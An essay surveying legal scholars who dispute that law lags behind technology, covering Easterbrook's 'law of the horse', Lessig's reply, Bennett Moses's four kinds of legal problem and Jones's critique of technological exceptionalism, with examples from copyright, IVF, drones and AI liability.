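# Legal scholars who dispute that law lags behind technology

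## The claim that law cannot keep up, and Easterbrook's case for general rules

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than law can respond. Lawyers and engineers have made the claim about the internet, genetic testing and nanotechnology, and many now make it about artificial intelligence. They usually propose writing new law for the new technology, and writing it sooner. Some legal scholars reject the claim, while others accept it but reject the proposal. Frank Easterbrook, an American federal judge, granted in 1996 that law was behind but argued against tailoring it to computers. Since 2007, Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian law professor, has replaced the image of a race between law and technology with four kinds of legal problem. Meg Leta Jones, an American scholar of law and technology, argued in 2018 that technology does not drive law.

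Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) probably make the fullest case for the pacing problem, in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Half of their case consists of growth curves. The cost of DNA sequencing had fallen about 100,000-fold in a decade, and the number of internet hosts had grown from 213 in 1981 to more than 541 million in 2008. The other half of their case is that institutions have been slowing down. Congress can take up only a fraction of the issues before it, tends to act after a crisis, and may then leave a statute unchanged for decades. Agencies must support each new rule with more analysis than they once did, partly so that it survives a court challenge. Administrative lawyers call the resulting rigidity "ossification". Courts deliberately follow precedent, and a single lawsuit can take years.

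There are good examples of law failing to keep up with technology. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that tests showed to cause cancer in people or animals. Later research suggested that at least half of all chemicals cause some form of cancer in animals at very high doses, and regulators tried to exempt additives that posed trivial risks. Judges told them that only Congress could change the rule, which it did in 1996. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled on Microsoft business practices that were six years old, and the judges remarked that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

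Still, the evidence that law changes slowly is weaker than the evidence that technology changes quickly. Anyone can plot the price of DNA sequencing over time, but there is no comparable series for law, only cases like these and many experts who believe the rules in their own field are out of date. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert acknowledge that scholars dispute the extent of ossification, and that waiting is sometimes wise because an early rule can lock in an inferior technology. The food-additive ban also does not fit the claim well. Toxicology changed, but the ban's absolute wording left regulators and judges no room to adjust.

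How quickly a law ages depends in part on that kind of drafting choice. A technology-specific law names the technology it governs, while a technology-neutral law describes conduct or an outcome and applies whatever technology someone uses. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, gives an American example of each. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 made it a crime to gain unauthorized access to certain computers, when legislators were thinking of hackers breaking into government systems. Congress widened it in 1996 to cover, in effect, every machine on the internet. Once computers were common at work, prosecutors could argue that an employee who checked personal email against company policy had committed a federal offence. The Supreme Court rejected that reading only in 2021, by six votes to three, in the case of a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database for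 private reasons.

The technology-neutral example is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. It covers a fake countdown timer on a shopping site as well as a lie in a newspaper advertisement, and Congress did not have to amend it when shops moved online. But Dickinson notes that Congress tried to draft the Copyright Act of 1976 neutrally, and that home video recorders and then streaming still led to disputes its drafters had not foreseen.

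### Easterbrook and the law of the horse

Easterbrook sat on the federal appeals court in Chicago and taught at the University of Chicago's law school, which invited him to speak about property at a symposium on the law of cyberspace. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, Easterbrook (1996) argued in effect that the law of cyberspace was not a distinct subject. The title came from Gerhard Casper, a former dean who was proud that the school offered no course called "The Law of the Horse".

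Easterbrook argued that lawyers' beliefs about computers, and their predictions about new technology, are very likely to be false. He included himself, saying that what he knew about cyberspace would be out of date in five years, if not five months. Anyone who tailors law to a technology relies on such predictions and so, he concluded, should hesitate.

Many cases involve horses, because people sell them, race them, treat their illnesses and get kicked by them. A course that gathered all these cases would be shallow, because the involvement of a horse seldom decides the case. Sales fall under commercial law, and kicks fall under tort law, the law of wrongs for which an injured person can sue. A student who read every reported horse-kick case would still not know tort law very well. Easterbrook thought that even someone entering the horse trade would do better to study property, torts and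 commercial transactions, with a few horse cases included alongside cases about cucumbers and cats.

Dutch criminal courts have come close to testing this advice, as Leenes (2019) describes in *Of Horses and Other Animals of Cyberspace*. The first case involved a dentist in The Hague who tampered with his meter to get free electricity. The criminal code punished the taking of "goods", which lawyers had understood as things a thief can carry away. In 1921 the Dutch Supreme Court used purposive interpretation, which means reading a rule in light of its purpose. It held that electricity counted as goods because the rule existed to protect people's assets and electricity was an asset. The court later held that money in a bank account counted too. A court in Arnhem treated computer data as goods in 1983, but the Supreme Court rejected that view in 1996, because someone whose files a thief copies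 still has the files. In 2012 it held that a mask and an amulet in the online game Runescape were goods, since only one player can hold them at a time.

These cases mostly support Easterbrook. Judges were able to apply a general rule about theft to electricity, bank credit and a virtual amulet by asking what theft is. But the question of copied files stayed open for thirteen years, and before it was settled the legislature added data to the extortion provision, in a 1993 statute on computer crime. Some legal scholars had also objected from the start that stretching "goods" to cover electricity broke the principle that criminal law should punish only what it plainly forbids.

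After discussing the horse, Easterbrook gave his main conclusion: develop a sound law of intellectual property, then apply it to computer networks. He admitted that nobody had yet developed such a law. He asked why patents should last seventeen years and trademarks forever. His main example was the office photocopier. American copyright law lets people copy without permission when the copying is "fair use", but nobody could say in general whether a researcher might photocopy journal articles. Federal courts had given opposite answers, and the Supreme Court had split four to four. A clearing house asked users to send in fifty cents a page, but hardly anyone did. Publishers raised subscription prices instead, and Easterbrook's law school had just dropped a journal that cost $750 a year.

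Easterbrook conceded that law lags behind technology. Lawyers, he said, were "so far behind in matching law to a well-understood technology" that they stood little chance with computers, which were changing much faster. This concedes more than the pacing problem requires, because law had lagged even on the photocopier, which was not changing quickly. Judges had been arguing about it for more than twenty years, and the rights were still vague. On Easterbrook's account, speed makes matters worse, since legislators err most when technology is moving quickly, but the underlying fault is bad general law. A special statute for computers would leave that fault in place and add guesswork.

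Easterbrook thought lawmakers should do "by and large, nothing." He wanted people to make their own arrangements and, where that was not enough, lawyers to keep doing what they had been doing, because existing property principles already dealt with most behaviour online. He allowed that cheaper copying might justify more prosecutors, but no change in the substance of the law.

Easterbrook's argument draws on the work of the economist Ronald Coase. If everyone knows who holds a right, and bargaining costs little, people will trade the right until it reaches whoever values it most, so a legislator's first guess about who should have it matters less. Easterbrook made three proposals to support such trades. First, lawmakers should make existing rules clearer. Second, they should create property rights where none exist. His example was internet domain names, which went to whoever asked first;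 in 1996, clinton96.org hosted a satire of the president's campaign. He suggested letting people bid for names and resell them. Third, he wanted institutions that reduce the cost of bargaining, such as a technical standard under which each file includes its own terms for copying and payment, and computers process the payment automatically.

De Conca (2025), in *The Law of the European Horse*, identifies a weakness in Easterbrook's argument: designing a market in domain names, or a standard for self-pricing files, requires exactly the grasp of technology that he says lawyers lack. Easterbrook's partial answer is that setting up a market takes less foresight than choosing its outcome, and that a bad initial assignment is easy to reverse if people can trade. This answer works for the domain-name auction but less well for the file standard, which depended on software that nobody had yet built.

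### Lessig's reply

Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who had been in the audience, replied three years later in *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig 1999). He accepted Easterbrook's test, that a specialised subject is worth studying only if it sheds light on law as a whole, and argued that cyberspace passes. According to Lessig, four things constrain what people do. Law threatens punishment by the state. Social norms also threaten punishment, but the community carries it out. Markets constrain through price. Architecture, by which Lessig meant the built and physical world, constrains without threats, as a wall does when it stops a snoop. In cyberspace the architecture is code, the software and hardware that determine what a user can do.

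Lessig's examples show why this matters to lawyers. In a shop, a child cannot easily pass for an adult, so a ban on selling pornography to minors works fairly well. On a website in the 1990s, children and adults looked the same, so an identical ban achieved far less. His second example is privacy. A shopper would notice an employee who followed her down the aisle and timed how long she looked at each item, and she could decide to shop elsewhere. A website can track her in the same way without her knowledge. Neither problem arose because law was late. The ban on sales to minors already existed, but it relied on the unstated assumption that sellers could usually see when a buyer was a child. Lessig added that governments can press the people who write code to change it, so a rule that fails online may need a change in the software more than a change in the statute.

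Lessig's argument may not answer Easterbrook. In the published version of *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig called Easterbrook's concern fair and said he was defending only the study of cyberspace law, not specialised fields in general. The legal scholar Andrew Murray later judged that Lessig had merely pleaded special circumstances and left key parts of the challenge unanswered, and Leenes thinks Murray is probably right. The examples suggest that Murray is right about legal doctrine, since knowing that code constrains behaviour does not tell a judge who wins a copyright case. But Easterbrook had needed the same insight himself. A file that enforces its own copying terms is regulation by architecture, and he turned to it because ordinary law had failed to make anyone send fifty cents to a clearing house.

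### People outside the bargain

Easterbrook acknowledged a limit to what private arrangements can do. He wanted copyright law to give authors control over electronic distribution, because authors who prefer free distribution can always allow it. If the law gave the right to the public instead, authors could regain it only from people they had a contract with, as an opera house can make its patrons promise not to record.

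Easterbrook made the point more bluntly as a judge the same year, in the Seventh Circuit's *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling telephone listings and sold them cheaply to consumers on disc, under a licence that barred commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and resold the listings online. Easterbrook's opinion held him to the licence. It explained that a contract, unlike a copyright, generally binds only the people who make it, while "strangers may do as they please". Someone who found the disc in the street would not be bound by the licence.

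By the same reasoning, a contract that cannot bind strangers cannot protect them either, unless the parties write in some protection. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. She was not a customer and had agreed to no terms, and no pedestrian can negotiate in advance with every company whose cars might pass. Competition, which Easterbrook trusted in *ProCD* to discipline sellers, did not protect her because she was not buying anything. Coase's bargains require parties who can find each other beforehand without too much trouble or expense.

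None of this undermines Easterbrook's argument for general rules. His own example of a person kicked by a horse is a tort case that involves no contract. Dickinson applies the argument to AI and shows that much of it carries over. When ChatGPT falsely stated that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery, the mayor had a legal theory without needing an AI statute. American common law, for instance, requires publication and fault for defamation, but it has never required that a human compose the words. People who are physically injured can turn to negligence and product liability. Dickinson concedes that when a neural network made the error, a victim may be unable to trace a crash to any particular mistake. He lists possible solutions, from shifting the burden of proof to the company to making it pay without proof of fault, but doesn't choose among them. That choice decides whether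 an injured bystander gets paid, and a court that imposed liability without fault on AI makers would be changing the law considerably, even if it did so under a general body of law.

Easterbrook's scheme needs clear rights even when the parties could bargain, and AI companies and publishers do not yet have them. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don’t Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, counts more than 1,300 docket entries in the suit that the *New York Times* brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, which was still in the trial court as of May 2026 with no end in sight. Much of the dispute is about fair use, the doctrine Easterbrook had found hopelessly vague when applied to photocopiers. Anthropic did reach one large bargain, a $1.5 billion settlement with a class of copyright holders, after a judge had ruled against it on the narrower ground of piracy and not for training its models.

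## Bennett Moses: four kinds of legal problem instead of a race

Easterbrook took it for granted that law was behind technology. Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, noticed that people who say this seldom define what keeping up would involve. She thought most inventions leave the law little catching up to do. Killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device, and the driver of the latest car must still follow the ordinary rules of the road.

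In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) examined the image of a race between law and technology. One judge had compared science to a hare and law to a tortoise, and another had described law as "marching with medicine but in the rear and limping a little". She objected that such images treat law and technology as two things, each at a measurable stage of progress, and that nobody explains why this is appropriate. A runner is behind when she has covered less of the same track, but the law of murder does not have to advance each time someone invents a weapon. Still, Bennett Moses thought the metaphor held "an important insight", because legal problems do often arise when technology changes. She wanted to know which problems arise and why.

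Her answer starts with the new things a technology lets people do. An electric can opener saves effort but raises no new legal questions. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) let infertile couples have a genetically related child, and it also created an industry and a new entity, the embryo outside the body. She agreed with Easterbrook that collecting cases just because they involve machines would be like studying the law of the horse. But railways, IVF and the internet all made new forms of conduct possible, and she found that these led to four kinds of legal problem.

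### The four problems

Sometimes a new activity needs special laws. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?*, gives the example of a statute Congress passed in 1893 to deal with the physical dangers of railways. Air brakes and automatic couplers could have saved many railway workers' lives, but only about one in six new American freight cars in 1890 had train brakes, and about a third had automatic couplers. The statute made safety equipment compulsory. Special laws can also encourage a technology, as when governments subsidised railways or required health insurers to cover IVF.

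A second problem is uncertainty about how existing law applies. This is less common than people assume. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes mocked a Vermont justice of the peace who felt unable to decide a case about a butter churn because he could find no law of churns. But some new things do not fit the old categories. In *Davis v. Davis*, a divorced couple in Tennessee disagreed about what to do with their frozen embryos. The trial judge held that human life begins at conception and gave the woman custody, as if deciding what was best for a child. An appeal court gave the couple joint control. The state's Supreme Court then held that embryos were neither persons nor property, though they deserved special respect, and it balanced the two adults' interests.

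IVF also made the word "mother" ambiguous. Adoption aside, a child's mother had always been both the woman who gave birth and the woman whose genes the child carried. Once one woman could supply the egg and another could carry the pregnancy, "the mother" in a custody rule could mean either of them.

The third problem is poor targeting, by which Bennett Moses means that a rule covers too much or too little for its purpose. American courts generally exclude a written statement if its author does not testify, but they made an exception for routine business records. One condition was that the record be the original entry or the first permanent copy. Companies then moved their accounts to computers, which constantly update records and discard the earlier versions. All a company could bring to court was a print-out, usually made for the trial. Read literally, the exception no longer covered ordinary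 business records, so many courts changed it to let them in.

Finally, a rule can become obsolete. Before Congress passed the Radio Act of 1927, stations often drowned each other out, and the only technical way to prevent this was to put them on different frequencies. That was a good reason for the government to grant exclusive rights to each frequency. Since the 1940s, engineers have developed ways for several transmitters to share a frequency without interference. Bennett Moses argued that lawmakers should reconsider exclusive rights because the main original reason for them had weakened, though private ownership might still be the best arrangement for other reasons.

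These categories overlap. If a park bans vehicles to keep out noise, the ban covers too much once some vehicles are silent, and it is obsolete once all of them are. The railway statute of 1893 also corrected a badly targeted rule. In 1842 a court held that railway workers accepted the risks of the job, partly because it thought workers were best placed to prevent accidents. Air brakes and couplers made the companies better placed than workers to prevent them, and the statute stopped companies that had not fitted the equipment from arguing that workers had accepted the risk.

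Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, sort the problems differently. In their example of a self-driving car, it may be unclear whether a speed limit written for human drivers applies to the car at all. They call this an application uncertainty, and it corresponds to Bennett Moses's second problem. It may also be unclear whether the limit should apply. If its purpose is to allow for slow human reactions, perhaps it shouldn't, but if its purpose is to save fuel, it still makes sense. They call this a normative uncertainty, and it takes in much of what she calls targeting and obsolescence. Crootof and Ard also ask who should decide, a question missing from her list of problems. A court can interpret the speed limit but cannot write a general traffic code. A legislature can write one but may lack the expertise, and a road-safety agency may know little about robots.

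### What a drafter can foresee

Laws are vague and badly targeted even when technology doesn't change, so Bennett Moses needs a reason to single technology out. She finds one in two philosophers who used the term "open texture" in different senses. H.L.A. Hart meant ordinary vagueness. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers a working car, but may or may not cover a bicycle or a toy car. A careful drafter can reduce this uncertainty by saying whether bicycles count. Friedrich Waismann meant that no definition can provide for everything that might happen. It seems obvious what a finch is until someone finds one that spontaneously explodes. A legislator who wrote "mother" in 1800 faced this problem, and more careful drafting would not have solved it.

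She makes a similar point about targeting. Legislators often choose a crude rule on purpose, because people can understand it and officials can enforce it. A later invention then upsets the balance they struck. In both cases, critics may say that lawmakers responded slowly, but they cannot fairly call the original law a mistake.

This account explains well why drafters are not always to blame, but it does not separate technology from other kinds of change as sharply as she suggests. For example, new findings in toxicology that the drafters had not foreseen undid the food-additive ban of 1958. Crootof and Ard claim more modestly that other kinds of social change raise some of the same issues, but seldom as often or as many at once.

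Supporters of technology-neutral law hope it will mean drafters don't have to foresee inventions. Bennett Moses tests that hope with an example about car brakes.

Suppose a legislature requires every vehicle to have ABS, the anti-lock system that keeps wheels from skidding. Manufacturers know exactly what to do, but a different system that stops the car just as quickly would be illegal. If the legislature instead requires every vehicle to stop from a certain speed within a certain distance, on a road covered by a certain depth of water, any type of braking system can pass. But a future car with mediocre brakes would fail even if it kept people safe in some other way, perhaps by bouncing harmlessly off whatever it hit.

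The legislature could go further and require tests showing that a vehicle will not collide harmfully with a stationary object that the driver can see from a certain distance. The bouncing car would pass, but the rule would not deal with the dangers of a flying car or a *Star Trek* transporter. The legislature could even enact its ultimate purpose: "All must act so as to preserve human life". That rule would cover every possible technology, but Bennett Moses calls it ridiculous. People would disagree about how to weigh life against other goals, such as economic efficiency, and carmakers would be unlikely to design safer cars because of it. As the rules become broader, they cover more technologies but give people less guidance about how to act.

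Bennett Moses thinks careful drafting can still help. A legislature can aim for the most general wording that still tells people what to do, and can avoid using a familiar object as shorthand for a wider idea. American rules on pre-trial disclosure, written in the 1930s, listed "documents, papers, books, accounts, letters" and other physical things, so in 1970 the rule-makers had to add computer data. Some purposes also work well when stated very generally. Her example is the law against accumulating market power, which is likely to treat unforeseen technologies fairly.

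Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" practices, is nearly as general as the rule about preserving life, although it looks like another example. It works because a commission and the courts have spent decades deciding what counts as unfair. This supports her next step, to stop relying on one statute to do everything.

### Agencies, judges and law reformers

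Bennett Moses proposes that legislatures set fairly general goals and leave the details to agencies. She argues that an agency with technical experts can usually change a rule faster than a legislature can. For example, instead of writing a braking rule, a legislature could authorise an agency to regulate the safe design of vehicles. The agency could then write the stopping-distance test and replace it when better technology arrived. It would still have no power over a means of travel that was not a vehicle, but that problem would come up less often than problems with the test.

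Agencies could also settle uncertainties that nobody had planned for. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, which the US Supreme Court set out in 1984, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administered. Bennett Moses thought this restored certainty sooner than waiting for courts to interpret the law on their own. She acknowledged limits to the doctrine, for instance where two agencies had overlapping powers.

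The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. They may learn from the agency's view, but they cannot defer to it just because the statute is unclear. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, for example to decide what is "reasonable", and courts must respect that within limits. A vehicle-safety agency with such a power could still replace an outdated braking test. But when it is unclear whether an old word covers a new device, the kind of uncertainty Bennett Moses thought drafters could not prevent, the agency can no longer give an answer that binds the courts.

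Broadband regulation shows what has changed. A 1996 statute distinguishes "telecommunications" services, which the Federal Communications Commission can regulate strictly, from "information" services, which it mostly cannot. The commission put broadband in the stricter category in 2015, took it out in 2017 and put it back in 2024. A federal appeals court upheld the first two classifications under *Chevron*. In January 2025 another appeals court relied on *Loper Bright* to decide the question itself, and held that broadband was an information service. The loss of *Chevron* weakens Bennett Moses's remedy, but less than it appears to, because the quick answers *Chevron* gave could change with each new administration. Some countries also had no such doctrine to lose. Australia's High Court declined to adopt it in 2000.

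Agencies also face the rulemaking delays that Marchant, Allenby and Herkert described, which have little to do with *Chevron*. *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism*, a 2025 Georgetown concept paper, describes American regulators as struggling with the harms of the information economy. An agency may still be faster than Congress, which is all that Bennett Moses claimed, but it could meet that standard and still be slow.

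With agencies weaker, more depends on judges. Bennett Moses wants them to use purposive interpretation, as the Dutch Supreme Court did when it treated electricity as goods. She rejects a bolder proposal by the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who wanted judges to be able to strike out obsolete statutes. She thinks obsolescence, only one of the four problems, is too small a part of the whole to justify giving judges so much power.

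Her own discussion of genetic testing shows that help from judges can be uncertain. American disability law protected people whom an employer regarded as having a disability. In 1995 the responsible agency said that this covered someone whose genetic test showed a risk of future illness. The Supreme Court later reasoned that because the statute used the present tense, "limits", it did not protect people whose disabilities were only potential. A court that interpreted the statute in light of its purpose could easily have decided otherwise. Congress passed a separate statute against genetic discrimination in 2008.

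Agencies and judges mostly deal with rules that already exist. To find out where new ones may be needed, Bennett Moses offers law reform bodies a procedure with seven steps:

1. List the things, activities and relationships that a technology makes possible, and any that it replaces.
2. Ask whether the law should ban or restrict any of them.
3. List the existing legal rules and, as far as possible, the purpose of each.
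4. Ask whether any rule serves its purpose only because an old thing existed or a new thing did not.
5. Ask whether each rule applies to each new thing, and note any doubts.
6. Where a rule does not apply, ask whether its purpose suggests that it should.
7. Where a rule does apply, ask whether its purpose supports that result.

An old rule of English law, which Bennett Moses discussed in 2003, shows how the steps work. A landowner was said to own the air above the land, up to the heavens. Ballooning made it possible to cross other people's land without touching it (step 1). The rule had caused no trouble before because only the landowner could use the air (step 4). Read literally, it also applied to balloonists (step 5), who would have trespassed on every field they crossed, for no obvious purpose (step 7). In 1815, in a case about a board that overhung a garden, an English court cited this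 difficulty as a reason to read the rule narrowly. Aeroplanes and satellites raised the question again, and Crootof and Ard report that American courts have yet to say clearly how far up a landowner's rights extend against drones.

Bennett Moses admits that carrying out all seven steps rigorously might take a professional lifetime, though an experienced lawyer can leave out most of the rules. Step 2 depends on the values of whoever carries it out. Step 1 is probably the weakest, because early in a technology's life it requires the kind of prediction that Easterbrook thought lawyers were bad at. The procedure is more convincing as a check on people who call for reform. They have to name the rule that has stopped working and explain what technology did to it, which is hard if they are using a new invention as an excuse to change a rule they never liked.

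### The pacing problem under another name

An obvious objection is that Bennett Moses has only renamed the pacing problem. If courts and legislatures take years to deal with her four problems, law is still behind. Gary Marchant cited her 2007 article this way in his chapter of the 2011 book on the pacing problem. He cited it when describing a growing gap, and listed her four problems as possible results of law's failure to keep pace.

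This point has considerable merit. Bennett Moses wrote in 2003 that the rate at which law is clarified or amended to deal with such problems might be thought of as its rate of "adaptation", and a rate can be too slow. Some of her examples plainly involve delay. Workers were dying while Congress considered railway brakes. Engineers were finding ways to share radio frequencies in the 1940s, and she still described the legal consequences as unfinished in 2007. Thirteen years passed between the agency's statement on genetic discrimination and the statute that settled the matter.

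But in her account, faster lawmaking, the remedy that Marchant's diagnosis suggests, does not help with every kind of problem. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 is her best example. Congress wanted copyright owners to be paid for digital copying, and it wrote the statute for digital tape, the technology people used for such copying at the time. People then began copying music over the internet, and the statute did little for copyright owners. Congress had acted early enough, but it had tied the law to a technology that people soon stopped using.

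Bennett Moses developed this point in a chapter of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, the same book in which Marchant cited her. She described four disadvantages of rules written specially for one technology: they may leave gaps, they add the cost of running several legal regimes side by side, they tend to be written as if the technology will not change, and they give narrow groups a chance to obtain favourable treatment. She concluded that lawmakers should decide case by case whether such rules are worth having. She is more open to a special statute, provided someone can show its purpose, than Dickinson, who thinks the greater danger is a hurried response that sacrifices the durability and generality of existing law.

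It is harder to say whether the gap is growing. Bennett Moses says that legal problems caused by new technology are "relatively rare and quite specific". Her evidence is a set of examples: traffic laws apply to cars with electric windows, and a Massachusetts court had little trouble treating a name typed at the end of an email like one at the end of a telegram. Crootof and Ard call the idea that law cannot keep up a "facile but persistent claim" and say that delays exist but are the exception. None of these scholars counted the delays, and neither did Marchant.

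Even if such problems are rare, they could accumulate. If people gain new abilities twice as often, and courts and agencies resolve the questions these raise no faster, the number of unanswered questions will grow. Bennett Moses seems to accept something like this when she writes that faster technological change makes a methodical approach more urgent. Delay can also make a problem harder to fix. Crootof and Ard point out that lawmakers may have only a short time to act before a technology becomes so established that it is difficult to change course. So Bennett Moses's criticism leaves room for a modest version of the pacing problem, one about particular rules and the institutions responsible for them.

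## Jones: technology does not drive law

Bennett Moses's procedure starts with what a new technology lets people do and then turns to the law. Many legal scholars work in that order. Meg Leta Jones argues that they often do so because they mistakenly accept technological exceptionalism, the view that some technologies are so new in kind that they require systematic legal change.

Jones took her definition from Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, Calo (2015) called a technology exceptional when its arrival in everyday life "requires a systematic change to the law or legal institutions" to preserve an existing balance of values or, if necessary, replace it. He meant this as a middle position between some early writers, who thought that no existing legal system could govern the internet, and Easterbrook, who saw no need for a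 separate field. Calo's historical examples included railways, which arguably hastened the spread of negligence as the test of liability, and radio, for which Congress created a separate commission.

Calo expected robots to join the list because of three qualities. The first is what he called embodiment, meaning that robots run on software but can physically hurt people. American courts had largely shielded software makers from liability, and few people would think of suing Microsoft because Word froze and lost a manuscript. That protection is harder to justify when a robot breaks someone's arm. The second is emergence, meaning useful behaviour that nobody predicted. This is a problem for negligence law, which generally holds people responsible only for harm they could have foreseen. The third is social valence, meaning that people respond to robots somewhat as they do to living things. A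 soldier in Iraq, for example, ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a disabled robot. Tort law can compensate someone who is hurt while rescuing a person, but not while rescuing a possession, and Calo doubted that robots fit neatly into either category.

Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, replied the same year in *The Path of Robotics Law* (Balkin 2015) that it was unhelpful to speak of a technology's "essential qualities". In 1991 people might have said that the internet was essentially anonymous and unaffected by borders. By 1999 it was clearer that governments could control some of the traffic and that users were less anonymous than they had supposed. Balkin also argued that physical injury by robots stands out to American lawyers partly because judges and Congress had already chosen to limit liability for many of the other harms that software and websites cause.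 If they had made software companies pay for lost manuscripts, a robot that breaks someone's arm would seem less unusual.

Jones took Balkin's objection further in *Does Technology Drive Law?*, a 2017 working paper whose final version appeared in a law journal in 2018. She called exceptionalism a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops on its own course and causes social change. Researchers in science and technology studies, who examine how society and technology shape each other, had criticised that view for three decades. Jones thought that legal scholars still assumed a one-way sequence in which a new technology appears and disrupts society, existing law falls short, and lawmakers respond. Anyone who assumes this sequence has partly accepted the pacing problem, because law can then only follow technology. Jones wrote that scholars who chase technologies in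 this way "unnecessarily accept a degree of irrelevance".

### The same technology in different countries

Jones proposed testing whether a technology's features drive law by comparing countries. If they did, the same sequence of disruption and legal change should appear in every country that adopted the technology.

Jones's first example is the camera, where she concluded that law was not following technology. American lawyers often trace their right to privacy to an 1890 article by Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, and explain the article as a response to cheap snapshots. But the Kodak of 1890 cost $25, and the company charged another $10 to develop a hundred pictures. The $1 Brownie, which Kodak advertised to children, did not appear until 1900. These dates support Jones only in part. By 1890 Eastman had been selling the Kodak for two years and amateurs had taken it up eagerly, so Warren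 and Brandeis were anticipating only the mass-market version, and their article was not yet law.

The foreign cases are stronger evidence. In 1867 the novelist Alexandre Dumas sued a photographer who was circulating pictures of him with his mistress. Dumas admitted that he had sold the rights, but the Paris court held that a person who had agreed to exposure could withdraw consent to protect his dignity. The case arose from photography, but the snapshot camera was still two decades away. Britain had snapshot cameras throughout the twentieth century, and its judges never created a general right to privacy. When the model Naomi Campbell sued over photographs of her leaving a Narcotics Anonymous meeting, the House of Lords in 2004 still had to fit her claim into the law on breach of confidence.

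Computers also led to different laws in different countries. Hesse, a German state, and Sweden passed technology-specific laws. Hesse's 1970 data protection law applied only to automated processing, and Sweden's 1973 law barred anyone from putting personal records into machine-readable form without permission from a Data Inspection Board. France followed in 1978 and gave people a right not to have a machine alone make decisions with legal effects for them. In the United States, a government committee recommended technology-neutral safeguards in 1973 for all personal records, on paper or on computer, partly because a single standard would avoid arguments about which systems counted as automated. Congress applied similar principles to federal agencies in 1974 but passed no general law. Jones explains the difference by politics and history. Europeans associated personal records with the atrocities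 of earlier decades, whereas Americans tended to see computers as a cure for bias, corruption and waste.

Drones are her most recent case. Three American states suspended their use until legislators had considered the matter, and the Federal Aviation Administration in effect banned commercial flights until it had written rules. Britain's data protection regulator added drones to its code of practice for surveillance cameras. Germany applied its existing data protection law and an existing rule against publishing a person's picture without consent. American lawyers therefore saw drones as a newer means of surveillance than European lawyers did.

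Jones's account of drones contains some evidence against her view. European countries, like the United States, limited where drones could fly and how big they could be, and had licensing and insurance schemes. A heavy drone can fall on someone in any country, and this shared risk seems to have led to fairly similar safety rules. The differences she describes mostly concern privacy.

Jones compares how the United States and Canada treated the OncoMouse, a mouse that scientists had engineered to be prone to cancer. It became the first animal to receive an American patent. Canada refused to patent it, and in 2002 the Canadian Supreme Court ruled out patents on higher animals, although the two countries' patent statutes used almost identical words. In 1980 the US Supreme Court had allowed a patent on a bacterium, finding no relevant difference between living and non-living things. Many American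 lawyers therefore saw the mouse as a small further step, while Canadian lawyers saw it as far more novel.

### What the comparisons can prove

These cases are good evidence that a technology does not determine the content of the law, but they do not show that any country acted in time. Judging that would require comparing the date when people began to suffer harm with the date when the law dealt with it, and Jones seldom gives the earlier date. American drone makers complained that they were losing their lead while they waited for federal rules. Britain's experience suggests that this delay was avoidable, not that it didn't happen.

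Joshua Fairfield, an American law professor, draws a similar lesson more bluntly in *Runaway Technology* (2021): "Law can keep up." He considers the claim that it can't a particularly American problem, and propaganda from technology companies that want to avoid responsibility for the damage they do. Yet he also wants to speed law up, and he warns that unless reform begins now, the disconnect between democracy and technology will keep growing. That warning is close to the pacing problem, and he denies only that the gap is inevitable.

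It is also doubtful that Jones's test refutes Calo's definition. Calo asked what change a society would need to keep its existing balance of values. Countries start with different values and laws, so by his definition they should need different changes, and a technology could be exceptional in the United States but not in Germany. The test does count against the idea that a technology's essential qualities have the same legal effect everywhere. Jones had grounds for attributing that idea to Calo, who had written that the essential qualities of robotics "will drive a distinct conversation". But a technology can raise a question in many countries without determining how they answer it. Computers are the obvious reason that Hesse, Sweden and France all legislated on automated records within eight years of each other.

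After finding no exceptional technology in the comparisons, Jones goes further in the working paper and argues that there "could never" be one, because technology is much more than its function and people shape it from the first design to the latest use. This turns a historical claim into something close to a definition. If "technology" includes everything people do with a device and believe about it, nobody could trace a legal change to the device alone, and the history of cameras and computers would be unnecessary as evidence.

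Jones also concludes that "nothing necessitates legal change". Read literally, this is true, since a legislature can always leave injured people without a remedy. Calo's claim, however, was conditional. In one of his examples, someone buys a design file, prints a toothbrush at home and cuts their gums on it. American law generally makes commercial sellers pay for injuries from defective products even if they were not careless, but it treats only tangible things as products. No shop sold the toothbrush, and a court may decide that the file is not a product. A country doesn't have to protect this buyer, but if it wants to keep the protection that buyers used to have, it must change or reinterpret its rules.

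Jones writes that starting with a technology, finding a social problem connected with it and then proposing a legal change "remains a viable method" even if exceptionalism is false. She adds that this method can reveal a real effect of technology on society, which her own approach is poorly suited to finding. This concession leaves Bennett Moses's seven steps largely intact, since they don't assume that every country will reach the same answer.

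### The legal construction of technology

Jones wants scholars to spend more time studying how judges, legislators and officials decide what a technology is and whether it counts as new, a process she calls the legal construction of technology. Two US Supreme Court decisions from 2014 illustrate this process, since the engineering did not settle which of the two technologies would count as new. In *Riley v. California* the court treated a smartphone as unlike anything else the police might find in a suspect's pocket, because for many Americans it held "the privacies of life". In *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* a company used thousands of tiny antennas to send broadcast television to customers over the internet. The court compared this to older systems that copyright law already covered.

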